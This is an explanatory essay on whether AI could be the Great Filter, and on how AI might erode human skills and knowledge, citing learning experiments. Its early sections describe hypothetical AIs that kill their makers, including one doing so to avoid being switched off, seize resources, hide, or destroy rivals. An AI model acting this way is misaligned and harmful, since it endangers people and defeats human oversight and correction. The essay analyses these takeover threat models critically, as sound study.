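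Commenters on the post discuss another possibility, that civilisations die just before they build AI. The cause would presumably have to be a technology that every civilisation discovers immediately before AI. That seems unlikely, because different civilisations would probably discover things in different orders.

The usual argument for expecting AI to be dangerous also predicts that it will expand, so it is hard to answer the objection by supposing that an AI that kills its makers would stay on its home planet. In Bailey's account, AI endangers people because almost any goal gives it a reason to acquire resources. Nearly all the matter and energy within an AI's reach lies beyond its home planet. Bailey ends by imagining AIs that have outlived their makers and move through the cosmos, killing any living competitors that reveal themselves. If these AIs left visible traces, they would break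 the silence they are supposed to explain.

Katja Grace, whose three imaginary worlds showed how counting observers can favour a future filter, used similar reasoning to argue that a large AI takeover is less likely than it seems. If an AI is going to leave human control and reshape the reachable universe, we must be the first civilisation in roughly the whole observable past to get this far, since otherwise another civilisation's AI would already have reshaped our surroundings. All of the filter would also have to be behind us, so any evidence that some of it lies ahead is evidence against such a takeover.

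The self-indication assumption makes this effect much stronger. Suppose two worlds are equally likely at first. In one, we are the first civilisation to reach our stage, and civilisations at this stage go on to produce expanding AIs. In the other, a million civilisations have reached our stage, and something silent stops every one at that point. Under the assumption, the second world becomes a million times more likely than the first. Under the rival self-sampling assumption, the answer depends on whether AIs count as observers. If they do, a takeover would make us improbably early among all observers, so we should not expect one. If they don't, a takeover would cut short the series of human observers and make our place in it less unusual, so we should expect one.

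This would be little comfort even if everyone accepted the assumption. It lowers the odds of a takeover by an expanding AI only by raising the odds that something else stops us, possibly an AI disaster that leaves no machines behind.

The objection came up again in June 2026, in an online exchange among the economist Ben Golub, Robin Hanson, Anders Sandberg and the researcher Gavin Leech. Sandberg linked to *When two existential risks are better than one* (Miller, 2019). Miller treats the Great Filter and a hostile AI as risks that we can't both face. He argues that if we found convincing evidence for both, humanity should possibly be more optimistic than if we found it for only one.

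An example with invented numbers shows when this works. Three futures are equally likely: a silent filter, an AI takeover, and survival. A warning sign of the filter has a 90% chance of appearing if the filter is coming, 30% if we will survive, and 3% if an AI takeover is coming. A warning sign of a takeover has the same chances with the two dangers swapped. Seeing one warning lowers the probability of survival from 33% to 24%, but seeing both raises it to about 63%, because each warning is strong evidence against the other danger.

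But this requires each warning to be stronger evidence against the other danger than against survival. If the chance of seeing a warning is instead 90% when the danger it warns of lies ahead and 9% in each of the other futures, the chance of survival falls from 8% after one warning to 5% after two. The Great Filter probably resembles this second case for anyone who hopes humanity will spread through space. Independent life on Mars, for example, would be evidence against peaceful expansion for the same reason it would be evidence against an expanding AI.

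### How an AI disaster could leave an empty sky

AI that destroys its makers can explain why we see no sign of other civilisations only if the machines then stop working, stay where they are, or spread without our noticing. Writers have proposed versions of each.

In Garrett's scenario, war destroys both the machines and their makers. Weapons under AI control could start a nuclear war before anybody had built an AI that could survive without people. The planet would then be silent, but might not stay that way. Hanson judged that even a full-scale nuclear war today would only delay the evolution of another advanced species. A war started by AI would also leave that possibility open unless its weapons were much more destructive. To be a filter, the war would have to destroy most complex life along with the data centres, or happen again each time a new civilisation arose.

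An AI might also attack people too soon. At first it would depend on them to run power stations, mine metals and make replacement chips. If it killed or crippled them before robots could do all of this, its hardware would gradually fail. An AI capable of defeating a whole civilisation seems unlikely to make this mistake, though a rushed or badly designed one might. Survivors could also rebuild and develop another AI, which might wait longer before attacking.

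In a comment on *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* (Raiden, 2016), a reader named Turchin points out that an AI could launch self-copying probes before it breaks down. A short-lived AI therefore explains the silence only if it fails before it can launch anything that lasts.

Perhaps the AIs are hiding. Naudé describes the dark forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Cixin Liu. No civilisation can be sure of another's intentions, and a weak one may suddenly become powerful, so each does best to keep quiet and destroy any other it finds. Naudé presents this as a game in which Earth decides whether to broadcast, and a civilisation that hears the broadcast can reply, do nothing, or strike. Replying gains it nothing, while striking removes a possible future enemy. It therefore strikes, so Earth does best not to broadcast.

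The result depends on the payoffs. The best choice might be different if civilisations could gain from contact or if a strike had serious drawbacks, and Naudé admits that an attacker might give away its own position. To hide, an AI would also have to do much more than avoid radio. It would have to keep its own star system and every other one looking natural for billions of years, and all other AIs would have to do the same. Naudé's second argument, that civilisations must colonise their surroundings before rivals do, makes this harder to believe.

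In a 2024 article for *Scientific American*, Martin Rees and Mario Livio wrote that machine evolution need not be aggressive or expansionist, because it would not involve natural selection. The post *We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion, but does it really?* replies that an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers is unlikely to lose all interest in expansion afterwards. It concludes that either the event that kills the makers also destroys the machines, or humanity is the first species in the galaxy to come this far.

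That reply is persuasive but has some exceptions. An AI might kill people only to stop them from switching it off, and have no other goal. One reader of *The great filter is early or AI is hard* suggests that designers might control an AI by limiting it to a single stream of resources, leaving it with no interest in anything beyond its planet. Another suggests an AI that destroys all life on its planet to end suffering, although that goal would seem to give it a reason to visit other inhabited planets.

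Natural selection could also return without anyone intending it. If an AI made many copies of itself and a few tended to spread more than the rest, those few would end up with most of the territory, as Hanson argued for living settlers. An AI that stayed at home would have to prevent such differences for as long as it lasted. An entrenched world government would face the same task, and a machine might be better at it than a government of people.

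Sergey Popov, in a May 2026 article for the Russian newspaper *Troitsky Variant*, describes how AI could keep a civilisation at home without harming anybody. Sergey Ivliev reports Popov's argument in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. As a civilisation grows too complex for its people to manage, they hand more of their largest decisions to AI. If their plans to settle the galaxy rest mainly on prestige and romance, a rational AI adviser may talk them out of going. This would count as a Great Filter if it happened in nearly every civilisation, even though the AI's makers would still be alive.

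Ivliev agrees that AI might reject empires and heroic voyages but argues that it would still want backups, because everything a civilisation values is at risk while it stays in one place. Sending probes elsewhere would take little energy. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly what sunlight delivers to a square kilometre near Earth's orbit in nine hours. About 10,000 star systems lie within a hundred light years, so a civilisation could send a probe to each by launching one a year for 10,000 years. If each successful probe then built two or three more, there could be between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years.

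Ivliev's condition for sending probes is pV > c, where p is the chance of a catastrophe at home per billion years, V is the value of preserving the civilisation, and c is the cost of the programme. Since c is tiny, almost any concern for the future should be enough to justify sending them. The inequality omits the danger that the probes create, for example by evolving into rivals. Ivliev answers that a careful AI could limit how often the probes copy themselves and build in ways to shut them down. His argument doesn't have to persuade every civilisation, because Popov's explanation works only if virtually all of them refuse to send probes. A single exception could spread across the galaxy in about ten million years.

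The objection that an AI takeover should be visible is weaker if machines spread as small probes that use little power. Still, Ivliev doesn't think the galaxy is full of such machines. An old civilisation that spread this way should have left at least a few probes in or near our solar system, and nobody has found one, although few people have looked. Ivliev prefers the explanation that no old civilisation in our part of the galaxy ever built industry in space that could maintain and extend itself without people. We may be 50 to 200 years from building such industry, by an estimate that Ivliev calls heuristic.

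This puts the possible filter a step later than Garrett does. An AI could become superintelligent, ruin its makers and still fail to set up industry beyond its home planet. But a superintelligence with a working planet at its disposal would probably manage this eventually, so for AI to be the filter, the AI itself must also break down in most cases.

### Ten silent civilisations

In the June 2026 exchange, Leech estimated a 27% chance of silent ruin for each civilisation, using numbers Leech called made up. If ten civilisations reached our stage and their fates were independent, the chance that all ten ended this way would be 0.27¹⁰, or about two in a million. Silent ruin could therefore be a serious danger to each civilisation and still be a very poor explanation for the silence of all ten.

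The table shows how quickly this gets worse. Its last column gives the chance of silent ruin that each civilisation would have to face for a 50% chance that all of them fell silent.

| Civilisations at our stage | Chance that all fall silent, at 27% each | Chance each would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.0002% | 93.3% |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻⁵⁶⁹ | 99.93% |
| 50 million | effectively zero | 99.9999986% |

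The multiplication is valid only if the cases are independent. Suppose the 27% instead expresses our uncertainty about a single fact that is the same everywhere, such as whether every superintelligence breaks down soon after killing its makers. All ten civilisations fall silent if this is true and none do if it is false, so the chance that all ten fall silent is 27%. It would still be 27% for fifty million civilisations.

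A mixture of the two behaves almost like the shared case. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a universal cause, and the rest of the 27% comes from accidents that strike civilisations separately. The chance that all ten fall silent is still about 10%, nearly all of it from the universal cause. So AI can be the Great Filter only if something about it destroys and silences civilisations on every planet.

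A universal cause is possible, because mathematics and physics are the same everywhere. Perhaps research on AI always leads to an easily made weapon that destroys machines as thoroughly as people, or perhaps minds above a certain level of ability always stop wanting to do anything. Nobody has shown that either is true. Many of the reasons people give for expecting a disaster on Earth are more local, such as rivalry between countries, careless companies and slow regulators. Out of millions of civilisations, at least a few would presumably have arranged these things better. Garrett proposes a universal cause, that every civilisation will probably misjudge how profoundly AI will affect it, but this mistake need not always be fatal.

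If we knew that ten other civilisations had reached our stage and that all were silent, we would have strong evidence for a shared cause. Leech's figure implies that this silence would be about 130,000 times more likely with a fully shared cause than with independent accidents. But nobody knows how many civilisations reached our stage, and if none did, we can't learn anything from the silence about which kind of danger AI is.

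An AI disaster can be likely without being the Great Filter. Suppose life is so hard to start that ours is the only civilisation in the observable universe. Then nobody else has ever built an AI, and astronomers would see the same thing whether the chance that ours will kill us is 1% or 90%. Even if many civilisations exist and AI destroys nine out of ten of them without leaving visible traces, it accounts for only one of the filter's twenty-one powers of ten. If AI destroys its makers but survives and spreads visibly, it accounts for none of the filter.

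## How could AI stop a society from producing capable people?

Habershaw's Eloi are an extreme case of what writers on AI call enfeeblement, in which a society has handed so much to machines that its people can no longer manage without them.

### A trillion years of learning

The computer scientist Stuart Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, or roughly ten years for each of the hundred billion or so people who have ever lived. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, a podcast interview, Russell argues that they had to learn because everything would otherwise have collapsed. Grades, praise and Nobel prizes exist mainly because societies needed people to learn. Once machines meet that need, Russell thinks, the habit of learning may "decay very rapidly unless we take steps to avoid it".

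Russell points to children who grew up in the wild. They had some survival skills, but they did not speak, write poetry or try to understand physics. If scientific curiosity comes from culture rather than nature, a culture can stop producing it.

People also learn for reasons other than need. Chess players still study the game decades after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. But a society also needs enough people in the right places to learn things that few would study for fun, such as how to restart a power grid.

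A well-designed AI might refuse to do everything for us, as parents eventually stop tying a child's shoelaces. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, doubts that we would put up with this for long. Effort is tiring, so we may choose to build machines that help us a little more than is good for us, and drift towards the future that E. M. Forster imagined in his story *The Machine Stops*.

*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) describes how people could lose their skills even if AI always acted in their best interests. AI comes to make better decisions than people do in one area after another, so anyone who insists on deciding for themselves gets worse results. Institutions start to prefer AI's decisions too. People then lose the abilities they no longer use, including critical thinking and even caring for one another, which makes them depend on AI still more.

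Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court puts a guardian in charge of someone's life. The singer Britney Spears lived under one for thirteen years, and Krook infers that humanity might also take a long time to recover. But Spears kept her abilities, and went on touring and performing throughout. A court only had to give back her authority over her life, whereas a society that had lost its skills would have to relearn them. Krook also calls the decline of human autonomy irrevocable, but the comparison suggests only that recovery would be slow.

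A 2025 paper in the journal *AI & Society* uses the term "capacity-hostile environments", which can describe surroundings that make it hard for people to develop and use their abilities. Willpower alone does little to overcome this. For example, a student determined to learn accountancy by doing it still needs an employer with accounting work to give them.

### From school to independent judgement

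The skill pipeline is the sequence of schooling, beginner's work and supervised practice that turns novices into experts. For example, an engineer at an electricity company might study mathematics and circuits, then get a job doing simple calculations. Senior engineers would correct her work, and after some years she could make decisions alone. AI could interrupt her progress at any of these stages.

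A university student can have AI do her exercises and hand in correct answers without doing the thinking the exercises were meant to require. Researchers have begun to run experiments that measure how much less students learn this way. The university may not notice, because its lecture halls are full and its students get good marks.

In her first job, she checks that each cable can carry its load. The company could give this work to AI and get the results sooner. But she also gets to know the network by doing the work, and the company pays her while she learns.

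When a senior engineer corrects a trainee's calculations, he might explain why a figure that satisfies the manual would still cause trouble on a hot day. Much of what he passes on is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and contact with experts and which instructions do not fully capture. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that an apprentice unconsciously picks up rules that even the master could not state. The paper also cites research by Emanuel and colleagues at a large American company, where younger software engineers who worked in the same place as experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. If the senior engineer corrects AI's drafts instead of a trainee's, the company still gets good work, but no beginner learns from the corrections.

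Finally, she has to make decisions herself when something goes wrong. If her job is to approve what AI recommends, she may approve a thousand correct recommendations and get almost no practice at spotting a wrong one, or at acting when there is no recommendation.

Small losses at each stage add up. If AI caused a fifth of learners to drop out at each of these four stages, only 41% of those who would otherwise have become experts would still do so (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Ide suggests that AI might also help novices by giving them a wide range of examples to learn from and guidance whenever they want it. This could make up for some lost schooling and correction, but it would not give anyone a paid job in which to practise.

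Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person once had. An engineer who has let AI do her calculations for five years will be slow at them, but with practice she can probably regain most of her ability. Someone who never learned to do them would have to learn from scratch. Krook uses "deskilling" for both cases, and one of Krook's main examples is about people who never learned. Kunst, who studied jobs and wages in more than 160 countries, found that technology had greatly reduced the number of craft jobs in manufacturing since the 1950s, so workers could no longer get the jobs that would have taught them the skills.

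For a society, people never learning a skill is a more serious problem than experts falling out of practice, because those experts can still teach. It is also harder to notice, because a company that stops training beginners keeps its experienced staff and may do very well until they retire.

### Who pays for the training?

Training a beginner takes an expert's time, and the beginner may leave as soon as the training ends. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* credits the economist Gary Becker with identifying this problem. The bank Goldman Sachs has little reason to spend millions training analysts if its rival JPMorgan can then hire them. Firms get around this by giving juniors work that earns money while they learn. For example, a law firm can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts.

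Suppose a firm spends $300,000 on training an analyst, whose routine work brings in $350,000 over the same period. The firm is $50,000 ahead even if the analyst leaves on the day the training ends. AI then becomes able to do most of the routine work very cheaply, so the analyst's work brings in only $100,000. The firm now loses $200,000 by training the analyst, and a rival that trains nobody can use the money it saves to offer the analyst a higher salary. Each firm would do better to let the others do the training, but if they all do this, there will soon be no trained analysts to hire.

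The analyst could pay for the training instead, but most beginners have little money. Borrowing is difficult because, as Ide points out, a lender cannot repossess a skill. So beginners work in exchange for training. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), the economist Luis Rayo calls this work "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge" and says it is vanishing.

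Garicano and Rayo (2025) built a mathematical model of this bargain in *Training in the Age of AI*. An apprentice has no money and cannot credibly promise to pay later, so the master stretches out the training and profits from the apprentice's work in the meantime. AI raises the floor, which is the least an apprentice must be able to do to be worth having. It may also raise the ceiling, which is what a fully trained person can do with AI's help. Apprenticeships are guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before if the ceiling is more than e (about 2.718) times the floor.

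A simplified calculation shows where e comes from. Suppose the apprentice works unpaid and can leave at any time to earn the full value of their current skills. Let K be the yearly output of a fully trained person, r the interest rate and T the length of the training in years. The master has to hold back some knowledge until the end to make staying worthwhile, so after t years the apprentice can produce at most K × e^(−r(T−t)). The master keeps this output, whose total value, discounted to the start of the training, is K × T × e^(−rT). That value is greatest when T = 1/r. At an interest rate of 10%, training therefore lasts ten years, and the apprentice starts with an output of K/e, or about 37% of a trained person's.

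If AI on its own produces less than K/e, the apprentice is more useful than AI from the first day, and the master has no reason to change anything. If AI produces more than that, the master has to train the apprentice to AI's level for free and can charge only for training beyond it. The table shows what happens as AI improves while K and the interest rate stay the same.

| Trained person's output divided by AI's | Length of training (years) | Value to the master (in years of a trained person's output) |
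|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Apprenticeships continue for a while after the ratio falls below e, because the master loses little at first. At a ratio of 2, the master has lost only about 6% of the value. The loss becomes severe as AI approaches the level of a trained person, and apprenticeships end when the value no longer covers the cost of hiring and teaching.

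In Garicano and Rayo's model, apprenticeships recover if the output of a trained person working with AI rises faster than the output of AI alone. Kellogg Insight also describes other ways to rescue them. Apprentices could agree to work for lower pay for some years after their training, governments could offer grants or loans, or universities could bring students above AI's level before they start work. Rayo prefers the last option, but it becomes harder every time AI improves. If AI alone ever did as well as a trained person working with AI, a master could not profit from teaching at all.

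### When a profession shrinks and when it collapses

If fewer people start training, it takes a long time to affect the number of experts. Suppose a profession has 100,000 experts, evenly spread in age. Training takes ten years and a career lasts thirty, so about 3,333 experts retire each year and 3,333 trainees replace them. Then the number of people starting training halves and stays at that level.

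| Years after entry halves | New experts each year | Number of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,333 | 100,000 |
| 10 | falls to 1,667 | 100,000 |
| 20 | 1,667 | 83,000 |
| 30 | 1,667 | 67,000 |
| 40 | 1,667 | 50,000 |

The number of experts does not change for the first ten years, because people already in training keep qualifying. It then falls for thirty years and stops at 50,000, when retirements have also dropped to 1,667 a year. A society would probably notice having half as many doctors or engineers, but it would still have plenty of people who could teach. Getting an early warning would mean counting trainees instead of experts, which is why researchers are watching the hiring of beginners.

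For a profession to collapse, each loss of experts has to cause a further loss of trainees. The replacement number is the average number of new experts that one expert produces in a career. If it stays at 1, the profession keeps its size. If it stays at 0.5, each generation is half as large as the last, and a profession of 100,000 experts would have fewer than one left, on average, after seventeen generations. At thirty years to a generation, that would take about five centuries. At a replacement number of 0.9, it would take more than three thousand years.

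In the first illustration, the replacement number was below 1 only temporarily. Once the profession had shrunk to 50,000, its members were producing 50,000 successors over thirty years, so the replacement number returned to 1. It would have stayed at 0.5 only if entry had kept falling in proportion to the number of experts. This could happen if a shortage of teachers limited entry, or if young people lost interest in a profession as they met fewer of its members.

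When engineers become rare, their pay usually rises, more people want to become engineers, and firms have more reason to train them. AI could weaken this response. If machines do the work well, employers don't notice a shortage, pay doesn't rise, and the profession can keep shrinking. The shortage would become obvious only if the machines failed, and by then there might be few experts left.

Even a few remaining experts could be enough to rebuild a profession, though. If only 1,000 of the original 100,000 remained, and each could train ten successors in a career, the profession would be back to its old size in two generations. So a low replacement number would be permanent only if the last teachers died before anyone wanted to learn from them, or if something kept discouraging people from learning.

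### Fewer pupils for the best experts

Ide's model shows that AI could slow the growth of skill even if every beginner still found a job. In the model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each novice works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. An expert can't produce anything unless N routine tasks are done. Machines do I of them, so the expert hires N − I novices to do the rest.

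Ide assumes that N − I is greater than 1. Because each generation is the same size, there are then too few novices for all the experts, and the least skilled experts get none. Every novice therefore learns from the more skilled part of the previous generation, and skill rises over time. In the long run, output grows by a factor of (N − I)^θ each period, where θ is between 0 and 1 and is larger when extremely skilled experts are more common.

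In Ide's numerical example, each working expert has 1.7 novices, and output grows by about 30% per period. Machines that are twice as productive as novices then take over another 0.5 of a task per expert, leaving each expert with 1.2 novices. Output immediately jumps by 68%, partly because the machines are better and partly because the displaced novices go to experts who previously had none. But those experts are less skilled, so some novices now learn from worse teachers, and growth drops to about 10% per period. After three periods, output is no higher than it would have been without the new machines, and after four it is 16% lower.

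The best experts automate anyway, because they cannot charge for all the teaching they do. They have more applicants than places, but even a novice who would gladly pay to work for them can only offer to work for free. So when these experts replace a novice with a machine, they ignore much of what that novice would have learned and later taught to others.

In the example, skill keeps rising, only more slowly, which is still far from a society forgetting how to do things. Growth stops if each expert has one novice or fewer, and if the number is below one, some novices have nobody to learn from. If they also had no other way to learn, the number of novices per expert would be the replacement number. In the model, there are always some tasks that machines cannot do, so an AI that could do every task would be much more dangerous to the transmission of skill than the one in Ide's example.

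In this model, growth recovers whenever experts take on more novices again, but the economy does not automatically make up the growth it has already lost. Experts could take on more novices if new technology created work that only people can do, or if AI saved experts so much supervision time that they ran more projects and hired more novices overall. The second route requires machines to be much more productive than novices, and experts must not have to spend the saved time supervising the people who remain. Automating tasks from which novices learn nothing does no harm. Where AI reduces access to good mentors, Ide suggests taxing or limiting some uses of it, or subsidising junior jobs and residencies like those that train doctors.

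### When nobody adds to common knowledge

Only one of the three models contains a trap that a society may be unable to escape. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as what is wrong with this patient. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns something about both. The doctor benefits from treating the patient, while the addition to general knowledge mostly benefits other people. If AI recommends a good treatment, the doctor has less reason to work through the case, and the profession loses what it would have learned.

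The model makes three important assumptions. First, knowing about a particular case is worthless without general knowledge. Second, in the basic version of the model, AI gives advice on particular cases but adds nothing to general knowledge. Third, the world keeps changing, so general knowledge goes out of date unless people renew it.

Let X be the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely people know the general facts, let E be what people's efforts add in one period, and let D be how much the world changes. The stock in the next period is then given by

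1/X(next) = 1/(X + E) + D.

When the stock of general knowledge, X, is small, roughly D × X² of it goes out of date each period. If the stock falls to a tenth of its size, keeping it there takes a hundredth of the effort. But people also have less reason to make an effort, because learning about a particular case is less useful when general knowledge is poor. Whether the stock recovers depends on whether the effort needed to maintain it falls faster than the effort people make.

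Whether a small stock recovers or shrinks towards zero depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1%. If the elasticity is 2, a tenfold fall in a small stock reduces effort to about a tenth of its previous level, which is more than enough to rebuild the stock. If the elasticity is 6, effort falls to about a thousandth, and the stock keeps shrinking. The dividing line is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10% cut in the reward would reduce effort by about a third.

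Below an elasticity of 4, better AI lowers the level at which general knowledge settles, but any remaining stock grows back to that level. Above 4, a society keeps its general knowledge only if the stock stays above a tipping point, and otherwise loses all of it. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy no starting stock is large enough to prevent collapse. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) criticises summaries of the model for often leaving out this dependence on elasticity.

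The paper is purely theoretical, so it does not show which professions are above the line. Acemoglu and colleagues expect effort to be less elastic where institutions require a minimum of learning, as medicine does with its compulsory years of training. Sharing knowledge more widely also helps, because each person's effort then benefits more people, but the protection grows slowly. A very large community would have to roughly square its size to tolerate AI that is twice as accurate.

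To escape a decline, a government would first have to suspend AI's advice on particular cases, so that people had to learn again, and then permanently limit how accurate that advice could be. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes this as a moratorium followed by a cap. It works only if the stock of knowledge is still above the tipping point that would exist without AI. Below that point, a society keeps losing knowledge even after it switches AI off. This is closer to the permanent loss that a Great Filter requires than anything in the other two models.

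The trap depends heavily on the assumption that AI adds no general knowledge. In mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, AI already adds some. When Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this, knowledge no longer falls to zero, although it can still settle at a low level. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* describes how AI draws on the same stock of human knowledge, so its advice should get worse as the stock shrinks. The basic model instead holds AI's accuracy fixed. Worse advice would give people more reason to think for themselves, which could slow or stop the decline.

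In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model is alike and that the generations do not overlap, so the young learn with no older people around. Robbins argues that including older people would change the results on when knowledge is stable. Differences between people matter too. If a small minority kept studying and sharing what they learned, whatever the reward, their work would have the same effect in the equation as new knowledge from AI, and the stock of knowledge could never fall to zero. It might still settle far below what a society needs to run a power grid.

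## Do people learn less when AI does the work?

Handing exercises to AI weakens the skill pipeline only if people learn less as a result. Researchers have tested this with schoolchildren, undergraduates and professional programmers by letting some of them practise with AI, then giving everyone the same test without it. Some groups learned less than they would have without AI, and others learned more. A few studies have also followed doctors to see whether AI makes them lose a skill they already have.

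### A chatbot that gives the answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised on problems, then sat a closed-book exam on very similar ones. The sessions covered about 15% of the term's maths.

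The classes differed only in how pupils practised. One group had just their notes and textbooks. A second group also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give hints and never a full solution. Teachers had also supplied it with the correct answers and the mistakes pupils usually make.

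| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbooks only | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or about five marks out of a hundred. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but had no measurable effect on exam scores.

When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. They found no sign that its errors of logic carried over to the matching exam problems, as they might have if it had taught pupils bad methods. During practice, its arithmetic errors lowered pupils' marks about as much as its errors of logic did, although pupils who were reading the solutions should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. The most likely explanation is that pupils were copying,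 since their most common message to GPT Base was a request for the answer.

Pupils who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. A pupil who learns less without realising it may have no reason to change how they use AI.

Pupils took the exam straight after the practice, so the trial doesn't show what they remembered a month later. Practice also counted towards their final grades, which rewarded copying, and a school could easily change that. Even so, the trial is strong evidence that a chatbot can make people look more competent while they learn less, because the sample was large and the researchers assigned classes to the three groups at random.

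### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested people much closer to the workplace. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Each programmer had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half, chosen at random, had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

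The programmers who had AI averaged about 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged about 65%. (A summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the second figure as 67%, but a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz is closer to 15 percentage points than 17.) The difference is 0.74 standard deviations, a measure of how spread out scores are, so a typical programmer without AI would have beaten roughly three quarters of those who had it.

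The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill people need most if their job is to check what AI has written. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group, and had to work out the causes themselves. The AI group was not significantly faster, because some spent up to eleven minutes writing questions for the AI.

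Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix faults repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
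| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the twelve in the last three about 69%, slightly above the programmers who had no AI. This is weak evidence that AI does no harm to people who keep thinking, because the groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own way of working. Those who asked about concepts may have been better or more curious programmers to begin with.

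The session took about an hour. The programmers earned a flat fee, had instructions to finish as fast as possible, and had no reason to expect to use Trio again. Someone who needed it for work the following week might have paid more attention. On the other hand, the assistant was a chatbot running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents, which can do a whole task with much less human involvement, to reduce learning further.

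### AI tutors in real classrooms

GPT Tutor didn't harm pupils' learning in Turkey, but it didn't improve it either. Three larger trials reported in 2026 tested whether an AI tutor can improve learning, with results ranging from a substantial gain to a substantial loss.

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by a Google team and the organisation Fab AI, reports a learning gain in a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half of the classrooms used the Guided Learning feature of Google's Gemini in two of their four weekly maths lessons. The teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked on it in pairs with Gemini, and the teacher then led a discussion and summed up. About three quarters of Gemini's messages contained a question to guide the pupils, and only 2% gave a solution outright.

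These classrooms gained 0.26 standard deviations over the others, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. This is more than a year of extra progress at the usual pace of schools in poorer countries. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was also testing its own product, although an outside firm wrote and administered the tests. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials, lists 1,423 pupils in the trial's balanced panel (those with data from every round), about a fifth fewer than enrolled.

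Pupils who were already good at maths gained most. The benefit rose by about 0.2 for each standard deviation in a pupil's starting level, so a pupil one standard deviation below average gained very little. The trial also can't separate the effect of Gemini from that of the rest of the package, which included devices, work in pairs and lessons teachers had planned around Gemini. *Teaching with Gemini* describes the teachers' contribution as essential.

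*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied low-performing pupils at 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two years. Pupils chosen at random used Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, during their remedial maths sessions. The site included an AI tutor, Khanmigo, which the researchers had set to coach pupils without giving answers. The paper reports that maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as other studies have found for Khan Academy without AI.

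The pupils rarely used the tutor, so the trial provides little evidence about how regular use would affect them. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the tool is ready for a keen student but that "most students don't use it that way". A tutor that withholds answers protects learning only if pupils use it and don't get another chatbot to do the exercise for them.

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in several subjects at a large public university in the United States. In courses where only some sections had an AI tutor, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Students with the tutor also participated less in the course's online activities,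 by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated loss in grades was larger for students whose parents had not been to university.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor drew students away from activities that were already helping them. This harm would differ from copying, because even a tutor that explains everything well can leave students worse off if they skip the exercises. But final grades are a less reliable measure than a common exam, because instructors mark differently and grades may include credit for taking part. Across all the courses in the trial, the estimated loss was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

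Another university trial had the opposite result. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors built AI tools for problems they had noticed in their classes, and students learned more on average. Some tools gave guided practice and feedback outside class hours, and others played a character so that students could practise making decisions. The trial was too small to show which tools worked, and few classes used them a second time, so the benefit may not last. It may matter that the instructors knew what their tools were for. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that how AI is used depends on the instructor, the university and the course, so one person's experience is hard to apply to others.

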